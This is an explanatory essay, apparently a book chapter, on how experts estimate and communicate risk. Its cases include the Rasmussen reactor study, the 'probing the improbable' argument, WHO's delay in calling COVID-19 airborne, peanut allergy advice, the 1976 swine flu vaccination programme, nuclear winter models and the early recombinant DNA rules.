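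Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the subject, wrote to the regulator about his misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In 1977 the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety, and one worked for the electric power industry's research institute. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study honest and its method sound, but found its error bounds "greatly understated". They gave several reasons:

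- For many parts, the team had too little data on how often they failed.
- It had no good way to put numbers on common cause failures.
- Some of the statistical methods were simply wrong.
- It had dismissed fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible, and the reviewers were not convinced.

The reviewers could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because it had errors in both directions. For instance, Rasmussen's team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry to keep the reactor under control. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could tell. However, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too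 high, and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the executive summary, which was by far the most widely read part. They found that it described the report poorly, played down the uncertainty and did not show the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the regulator that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the report. The reviewers also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft, despite the promise in the press release to consider all 1,800 pages of comments carefully.

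On 18 January 1979, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported the method and wanted to use it more. Hendrie reports that it also told its staff to note how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped. American power reactors had by then run for about 450 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one happening in that time was only about 2%. A single accident can't refute that rate, but it is easier to explain if the true rate was higher, which the wider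 error bounds allowed.

The more detailed parts of the study look better in hindsight. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, minor disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and Three Mile Island involved all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. The study identified well what might go wrong in a reactor, but its estimates of how often were unreliable, and the press release was mostly about those estimates.

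### The chance that the argument is wrong

The regulator's distrust of numbers far below experience can be put into mathematical form, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did so. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. The probability that people actually need is:

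P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first product covers the case where the experts' argument holds, and the second the case where it has a serious flaw.

Suppose a committee puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a one in 1,000 chance of happening:

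P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the committee's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second product, so the committee could not lower it much by refining its estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the committee's figure were that low, the same two inputs would still give an answer of about one in a million.

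If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, though either is possible in principle, because nearly every alternative is higher. The same doubt would hardly change a stated risk of 10%.

Some critics object that this argument would make even dropping a pencil look dangerous, since nobody can be completely certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it relies heavily on a judgment of what is plausible, which is often what the experts are arguing about. Ord and colleagues also accept that their argument might be flawed. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take the committee's figure at face value, the overall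 risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the committee's figure.

### Where the two inputs could come from

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by starting with retracted papers. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. Researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share of papers that are flawed is probably higher still, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

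A second approach is to divide the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and ask how often each kind of thing goes wrong:

- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is reasonable for risk experts.
- **Model.** American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
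- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also produces heat.

Before a particle accelerator opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. Physicists used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of running. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

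All these rates come from other kinds of work, and it is hard to know whether to adjust them up or down. More people check a major safety report than an ordinary medical paper, but its writers often know which answer their employer would like, and Ord and colleagues think this kind of expectation probably biases models.

The other input, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold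 to assume such a low figure without a good argument for it.

Assuming that disaster is likely if the experts' argument is flawed would be just as bold as assuming it is unlikely, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for the Brookhaven accelerator rested partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if those collisions had destroyed the Earth, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form, and the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. A reasonable way to estimate the probability of disaster if the experts' main argument is flawed is to set that argument aside and ask what the remaining evidence suggests.

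A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. Physicists gave three reasons not to worry about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, those able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments are truly independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The ozone models of the early 1980s were not independent in this way, since they all left out the same reactions.

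The formula is also useful for less extreme risks, including BSE. The numbers here are invented and surely influenced by hindsight. Suppose that in 1989 there was a 90% chance that BSE behaved like scrapie, in which case the risk to people was one in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it didn't, in which case the risk was one in five. The total risk is about 2%, twenty times the figure from the scrapie argument alone. One in five is plausible because scientists already knew of a related human disease, kuru, that people in Papua New Guinea had caught by eating their dead. After the cat died in 1990, a reader might have raised the chance that BSE was unlike scrapie to 50%. The total would then have been about 10%, before allowing for any protection from the offal ban.

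## Why did official health advice stay wrong after contrary evidence appeared?

The death of a Siamese cat in 1990 gave the British government good reason to doubt that beef was safe, but it kept telling the public that beef was safe for nearly six years. Health authorities were also slow to change their advice on how COVID-19 spreads and on when babies should first eat peanuts. In both cases, they had never had strong evidence for the original advice but wanted strong evidence before reversing it.

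### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

A virus that infects the airways can spread in three main ways. A sick person can cough droplets into someone's eyes, nose or mouth. People can pick the virus up on their hands from surfaces. They can also breathe in aerosols, which are particles small enough to float. Keeping a metre apart, washing hands and putting up plastic screens help against droplets and dirty surfaces, but aerosols call for open windows, air filters and respirators, which are masks that seal around the face.

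The World Health Organization (WHO) settled early on the view that COVID-19 spread through droplets and surfaces. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021), WHO's director-general told a press conference on 11 February 2020 that the virus was airborne, then corrected himself and apologised for using a "military word". On 28 March, WHO posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called the opposite claim misinformation.

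WHO was less categorical in its technical brief *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), dated the next day. It accepted that airborne spread was possible during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a breathing tube down a patient's throat, and asked for more research on the air in ordinary wards. It also noted that the American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients. As with BSE, the public statement left out the caveats in the technical document.

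By then the virus had spread through a choir in Skagit County, Washington. On 10 March, 61 people attended a two-and-a-half-hour practice, and one of them had had cold-like symptoms for three days. *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice* (Hamner, Dubbel and colleagues, 2020) reports 53 cases among the 61, including that person. Tests confirmed 33 of them, and the other 20 were probable. Three people went to hospital, and two of them died.

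Hamner and colleagues thought that droplets and surfaces had many opportunities to spread the virus at the choir practice, and that singing might have added aerosols. The chairs stood only 6 to 10 inches apart, and people crowded around the racks to put them away. Airborne spread was also plausible because nobody reported touching anyone else and many members skipped the snacks. An outbreak in a Chinese restaurant was harder to explain without aerosols. Diners at separate tables caught the virus, and researchers found no sign of contact between the infected diner and the other parties in the video recordings.

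### The appeal by 239 scientists

On 1 April 2020 Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, sent WHO a petition from 36 specialists in fields including virology, medicine and building engineering. Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues (2023), in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*, describe a tense conference call two days later. On 16 April WHO replied that airborne spread was "mainly limited to aerosol generating procedures" in hospitals.

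The group then wrote an open letter, which two journals rejected. A reviewer for the second complained that it "raises fear" and argued that cases were already falling in countries that had done nothing about airborne spread. A third journal published it on 6 July, with the support of 239 scientists, as *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Morawska and Milton, 2020). Morawska and Milton asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding, and pointed out that opening doors and windows costs little. They admitted that the evidence for aerosol transmission was incomplete, but said the evidence for transmission by droplets and surfaces was "similarly incomplete".

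The next day Benedetta Allegranzi, who led WHO's work on infection control, acknowledged some emerging evidence but called it "not definitive", as KPBS (2020) reported. Two days later WHO issued a new brief, WHO's *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), in which it judged two unproven routes very differently:

| Route | Evidence WHO described | WHO's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Virus or its genetic material on surfaces for hours to days, but no report that directly showed anyone catching it that way | "a likely mode of transmission" |
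| Aerosols, outside medical procedures | Genetic material in some air samples but no live virus, and outbreaks in a choir, restaurants and fitness classes | "has not been demonstrated" |

WHO had some grounds for treating surface and airborne spread differently. Other respiratory viruses can spread on surfaces, and some health workers had looked after COVID-19 patients in ordinary medical masks without catching the disease. But live virus is hard to collect from air. According to Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, researchers have not collected the live pathogens that cause measles, chickenpox or tuberculosis from air either, though all three diseases are accepted as airborne. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* reports that almost everyone who tried to grow the coronavirus from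 surfaces had failed too.

### The five-micron mistake

In both briefs WHO defined aerosols as particles less than 5 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) and treated larger ones as droplets that spread disease only within about a metre. Basic physics contradicts this. In still air, a small droplet falls at a speed of roughly

*v* = *ρgd*² / 18*μ*

where *ρ* is the density of water, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *d* the droplet's diameter and *μ* the viscosity of air. A 5-micron droplet falls less than a millimetre per second and takes about half an hour to reach the floor from head height. A 100-micron droplet is 20 times as wide, so it falls about 400 times as fast and lands within seconds. The engineer William Wells worked out in 1934 that the boundary between falling and floating was at about 100 microns.

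Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the smaller figure back through decades of citations. Researchers studying workplace dust in the 1930s and 1940s had found that only particles of about 5 microns or less reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis, the first common disease that modern doctors accepted as airborne, infects people only if it gets that deep. Randall and colleagues think medical writers then confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. This is an inference, since they found no document that shows the confusion explicitly, but it fits the dates and the number. The coronavirus can also infect the nose and throat, so the deep-lung limit didn't apply to it.

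An older mistake made the number easy to believe. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an American health official, argued that most infections pass through close contact. Doctors had wrongly blamed bad air for cholera and malaria for centuries, and Chapin complained that people wouldn't avoid contact while they feared the air. But he took the fact that diseases spread easily at close range as evidence for droplets. Aerosols could also explain it, because they are most concentrated near the person breathing them out, much as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. Jimenez and colleagues argue that WHO repeated Chapin's inference in 2020.

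After Chapin, anyone who thought a disease was airborne had to rule out every other route. To do this for tuberculosis, Wells and his colleagues piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected. None did in a second group, which breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria. Nobody had to run such an experiment to show that a disease spread by droplets. A literature review published as the pandemic began found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route for any disease.

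### Who advised WHO, and what else it had to consider

Most members of WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital doctors who specialised in infectious diseases and preferred evidence from randomised trials, according to Greenhalgh and colleagues. Randall and colleagues say that WHO's infection-control committee included several experts on handwashing but none on airborne transmission. Aerosol scientists, who are mostly chemists, physicists and engineers, offered measurements, simulations and reconstructions of outbreaks, which many of the doctors considered weak evidence.

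The choice of panel members depended on the theory in dispute. If respiratory diseases spread by droplets and touch, the relevant experts are those in hospital infection control, and there is little reason to invite a physicist. But a panel drawn from one discipline may have nobody who can spot that discipline's mistakes.

WHO said it held its position because proof was lacking. It was also worried about the worldwide shortage of protective equipment. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe the "NOT airborne" post partly as a response to officials wearing scarce hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks. Jimenez and colleagues suggest further motives, including the cost of better ventilation, the fear that airborne disease causes, and embarrassment about backing down. These are outsiders' explanations, and it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

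A shortage of respirators is a good reason to ration them, but it isn't evidence about how a virus spreads. The American and European agencies kept the two questions separate by recommending airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, while accepting medical masks where respirators had run out. Japan's government had studied clusters of cases by March 2020 and told people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, without committing itself to a route of transmission. Japan had far fewer deaths than Western countries, but it also traced contacts thoroughly and controlled its borders, so the difference can't be due only to the advice on closed spaces.

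WHO changed its position in small steps. It published a ventilation guide in March 2021, and the next month it accepted that aerosols mattered but avoided the word "airborne". In December 2021 it used the word plainly on one of its web pages. In April 2024, after a long consultation with experts and other health agencies, it stopped dividing particles into droplets and aerosols. Under its new terminology, infected people give off "infectious respiratory particles" of many sizes, which others can inhale at short or long range.

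Most of the published criticism of WHO comes from a small group of researchers, including Morawska, Jimenez and Greenhalgh, who have written papers together. Many of them supported the 2020 appeal. The best confirmation of their criticism comes from WHO's own chief scientist, who conceded in November 2022 that the organization should have called the virus airborne "much earlier", based on the evidence then available. Morawska and colleagues believe many people died because of the delay, but accept that nobody can know how many.

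### The *Lancet* letter on the virus's origin

Scientists had also treated the question of the virus's origin as settled very early. On 19 February 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a letter from 27 scientists supporting Chinese colleagues, who were facing rumours and threats. The signatories condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and wrote that researchers overwhelmingly believed the virus came from wildlife.

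The signatories relied mainly on studies of the virus's genome. Those studies were fairly good evidence that nobody had engineered the virus as a weapon, but much weaker evidence against a laboratory worker accidentally catching a natural virus, because its genome might look the same either way. The signatories condemned every alternative to a natural origin together, which made the reasonable question of whether there had been a laboratory accident look as disreputable as wild rumours.

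They also declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity that had passed American government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. Many people suspected that the virus had come from that laboratory. Emails released in November 2020 showed that Daszak had drafted the letter, and *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him in June 2021. Readers needed to know about his interest even if the letter was right, just as they needed to know about Monsanto's part in the glyphosate review.

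WHO's advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals. It left the question open because China had not provided the information needed to investigate a laboratory accident, including records of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. The letter may turn out to be right about where the virus came from. The consensus it stated was still premature, because its signatories could not have known enough in February 2020 to dismiss the alternatives.

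### Peanuts

In 1998 the British health department, worried that more children were developing peanut allergy, advised families with a history of allergies to keep peanuts from their children until age three. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* notes that the department withdrew the advice in 2009 for lack of evidence. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk children in 2000 and withdrew it in 2008.

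The American committee admitted in 2000 that it had no conclusive studies, but thought delay was reasonable. Keeping a food away from a child who might become allergic to it sounds like common sense. There was also a Californian trial in which mothers and babies avoided milk, eggs and peanuts. The children had fewer food allergies at first, mostly because fewer were allergic to milk, but the difference had disappeared by age seven.

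Meanwhile, the share of American children reported in telephone surveys to have a peanut allergy rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. The advice was partly a response to the increase in allergies, so it can't have started that increase, but it clearly wasn't stopping it.

A comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel suggested that avoiding peanuts might even be harmful. About 1.85% of the British children were allergic to peanuts, compared with 0.17% of the Israeli children, although the two groups had similar ancestry. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that British parents typically avoided peanuts, while Israeli babies often ate Bamba, a puffed corn snack made with peanut butter. One proposed explanation is that babies with eczema are exposed to traces of peanut through broken skin, which can make them allergic, whereas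 eating peanut helps the immune system tolerate it. Keeping peanut out of babies' diets would then remove the protective exposure without preventing the harmful exposure through the skin.

Britain and Israel differ in many other ways, so the researchers ran a trial called Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP). They recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They left out another 76 whose strong skin reactions suggested that they were probably already allergic. Half of the 640, chosen at random, were to avoid peanut until the age of five. The other half were to eat it at least three times a week, about three teaspoons of peanut butter a week in all. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* and *Prevention of Food Allergy* give the results, published in 2015:

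| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoiding peanut | Allergic at five, eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All babies | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Eating peanut prevented about one allergy for every seven children who ate it. Parents knew which group their children were in, but doctors diagnosed the allergy by feeding the children peanut under supervision, so parents' beliefs are unlikely to explain such a large difference. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* reports that the protection lasted when the children stopped eating peanut for a year.

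The evidence for ordinary babies is weaker. In a second trial, 1,303 breastfed infants from the general population started eating six allergenic foods, including peanut, at either three months or six. The early group had slightly fewer food allergies, but the difference could have been due to chance, partly because many families found the early diet too hard to keep up.

Ten professional bodies backed giving peanut early to high-risk babies within months of the LEAP trial's results, and American guidelines in 2017 recommended starting as early as four to six months. In October 2025, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that diagnoses of peanut allergy among young American children had fallen from 0.79% before the new advice to 0.45% after the 2017 guidelines. In Melbourne, the share of babies who ate peanut in their first year rose from 22% to 86% over about a decade,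 but peanut allergy fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%, which could be chance. The trial evidence that early peanut works for high-risk babies is therefore much stronger than the evidence from these figures that the new advice has worked for everyone.

### Which side has to prove its case?

WHO and the paediatricians both started from a position they had inherited or found intuitive, and accepted it on thin evidence. They then held the alternative to a higher standard. A simple calculation shows how this can keep a mistaken belief alive even when people look at all the evidence. New evidence should change the odds of a claim as follows:

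new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose a committee thinks the odds are 4 to 1 against a virus spreading significantly through the air. Most infections happen at close range, but that is about equally likely whether or not the virus is airborne, so the odds stay the same. Three separate outbreaks then occur, each three times as likely if the virus is airborne as if it isn't. They multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, which makes them 27 to 4 in favour, a probability of about 87%.

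In July 2020 WHO discounted the choir and similar outbreaks because droplets and surfaces "could also explain" them. They could, but a possible explanation can still be much less likely than its rival. If a committee starts at 4 to 1 against and gives no weight to any outbreak with another possible explanation, it will stay at 4 to 1 until an outbreak rules out the alternatives. The numbers here are invented. Researchers are also more likely to write up dramatic outbreaks than dull ones, so the real evidence deserved some weight, but less than simple multiplication would give it.

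Demanding more proof for some advice can make sense when that advice would do more harm if it were wrong. Telling parents to feed peanuts to high-risk babies might have caused dangerous reactions if the theory that early exposure prevents allergy was wrong, so doctors had good reason to wait from 2008 to 2015 for a trial. The same reasoning favoured acting early on airborne spread of Covid-19, since opening a window does little harm even if the virus doesn't spread that way.

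No large trial, however, tested the advice to avoid peanuts until researchers proposed the opposite. Telling parents to keep a food from their children for three years is as much an intervention as telling them to serve it, but avoidance felt like doing nothing.

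## When have experts raised an alarm that proved too strong?

In March 1976, American health officials set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu virus that had made people ill at a single army base. The feared pandemic never came, and the episode became a standard example of experts raising a false alarm. The World Health Organization did the opposite in 2020, when it waited for proof before warning people that COVID-19 was airborne.

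### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, a training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. Most had that winter's ordinary flu, but some, including a soldier who died on 4 February, had a virus like one that infects pigs. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 known patients. The nine whom investigators interviewed had not been near pigs for months. Antibodies in recruits' blood suggested that the virus had infected about 230 of them. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, put the number at up to 500. Either number means that the virus was passing from person to person. But laboratories never found it in patients outside the base, and it had apparently died out at Fort Dix by the end of February.

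Flu specialists had good reasons to worry. The virus was related to the one they blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The last two times that flu had changed this much, in 1957 and 1968, a pandemic had followed. A weaker reason came from Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, who had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, a pattern he based on three pandemics.

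On 10 March the outside experts who advised the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss the findings. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. The committee agreed that a pandemic was possible, that companies should make a vaccine, and that officials should plan how to give it.

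The warning grew stronger as it moved up through the government. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500. The government's message left out the scientists' doubt that anything would happen, much as the official message on mad cow disease left out scientists' warning that they might be wrong.

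In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his colleague Millar, who helped run the programme, dispute part of this account. They write that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. But Sencer's own memo listed the 1918 death toll as its second numbered fact.

President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, and on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines. Everyone raised a hand when he asked whether to go ahead, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait for signs of a real threat, and several thought the meeting had been staged. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child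 in the United States".

### The question the committee never answered

One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked on 10 March at what point they should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. The organisers did not invite Alexander to meet the president.

Sencer's memo combined two decisions with different deadlines. The vaccine had to be made soon because it is grown in fertilised eggs, and the companies had finished that year's production and were about to slaughter their roosters. The injections could wait for months. Sencer opposed waiting because air travel could spread flu across the country within weeks, while a vaccination campaign would take two or three months and each injection needed another two weeks to work. His argument was serious, but the CDC's only written study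 of stockpiling relied on questionable assumptions, including that emergency clinics would close one day a week.

By June the case for vaccinating everyone had weakened. No further outbreaks had appeared, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was under way. Trials had also shown that a single dose worked poorly in children, who had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics. Sabin now argued for storing the vaccine and training volunteers who could vaccinate a neighbourhood in a day or two. State officials replied that their plans were too far along to change, and most of the advisers voted to carry on. The advisers had never agreed on what evidence would make them stop, so they did not treat months without a case as a reason to do so. Britain limited itself to a programme for high-risk groups and a small stockpile.

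Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people died soon after vaccination at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence. Among Americans in their early seventies, 10 to 12 in every 100,000 died each day, vaccinated or not, but the CDC published that figure only after the scare had started.

A real side effect appeared in November, when doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a spreading paralysis that can kill, though most patients recover. American doctors reported 1,098 cases between October and late January, according to *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, and 532 of those patients had recently had the swine flu vaccine. That is about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. A National Academies committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a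 causal link in adults. Few people would have refused the vaccine over a risk that small if swine flu had been spreading, but it wasn't, so the government stopped the programme on 16 December.

By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, about twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The programme caused one case of paralysis per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total, and prevented no known case of swine flu.

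The main accounts all come from people with some stake in the story. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote for Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, who had removed Sencer from the CDC. Sencer and Millar were defending their own work, and argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later. But even Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak is open to serious question. Neustadt and Fineberg don't object to making the vaccine, but they would have used it only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

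### Nuclear winter

By the spring of 1977 it was clear that there had been no swine flu pandemic. A forecast about nuclear war can't be checked that way, and after more than forty years scientists still disagree about how much alarm this one justifies.

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. The argument has four steps:

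1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. The fires send up black soot.
3. Some of the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight warms it, which lifts it higher and keeps it there for years.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures fall and crops fail.

In the study's main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures over land fell to between −15°C and −25°C, whatever the season. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans to supply heat or winds to carry it inland. The study acknowledged that oceans would soften the cold. Sagan had presented the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, about eight weeks before the paper appeared.

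In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported much milder results from a three-dimensional model that accounted for the oceans. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the climate effects of a nuclear war would be closer to autumn than to winter, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions were now extremely unlikely. They still thought the cooling could do harm, since a drop of a few degrees in the growing season can ruin a harvest. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large studies of the 1980s toned down the most extreme forecasts but still found that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling.

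Many people nevertheless remembered 1986 as the year when nuclear winter was debunked. From 2007, several of the original researchers and their colleagues returned to the subject with models that covered the upper atmosphere and the deep ocean and could simulate ten years. They found that the soot rose higher and stayed longer than in the models of the 1980s, so the milder results of 1986 had also depended on the limits of a model. In one simulation, India and Pakistan exploded a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, the fires put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the world cooled by more than 1°C. Other simulations found that a war between Russia and the United States, even with their smaller modern arsenals, could bring temperatures as low as those of the last ice age.

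The argument is now mostly about the second and third steps. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated a burning urban area and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. University researchers replied that the simulated area contained too little to burn. Evidence from real fires is mixed, and it comes from oil wells and forests rather than cities. Sagan warned in 1991 that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might damage harvests in Asia, but the smoke stayed low and did not damage them. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere.

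Ross, who writes for a magazine that campaigns for arms control, notices that scientists' views tend to vary with their employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories, which gain from a larger role for nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are wrong. Thompson and Schneider, who did more than anyone to tone down the original claims, worked at a civilian centre.

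Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee ran no models of its own and did not predict how any particular war would change the climate. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries could use today, and that some had assumed each side would fire everything it had, when about half was more likely. It also found particularly large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. It recommended that future studies model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single explosion, with different teams running the same scenarios so that their models could be compared.

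At the launch of the environmental effects study, the National Academies advised researchers to examine the range of possible outcomes rather than the extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A UN panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027.

In 1983, scientists predicted more extreme cold than the nuclear wars they described would cause. The broader warning, that smoke from a nuclear war could cause famine in countries that took no part in it, has held up much better, although nobody can yet say how many warheads that would take.

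### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. They acknowledged that the danger was potential and that nobody had demonstrated it. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

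In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could restart. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into detailed rules in 1976.

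Researchers then tested these fears and found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was hard to turn into a pathogen. In experiments on mice, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. The Institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt from the strictest ones.

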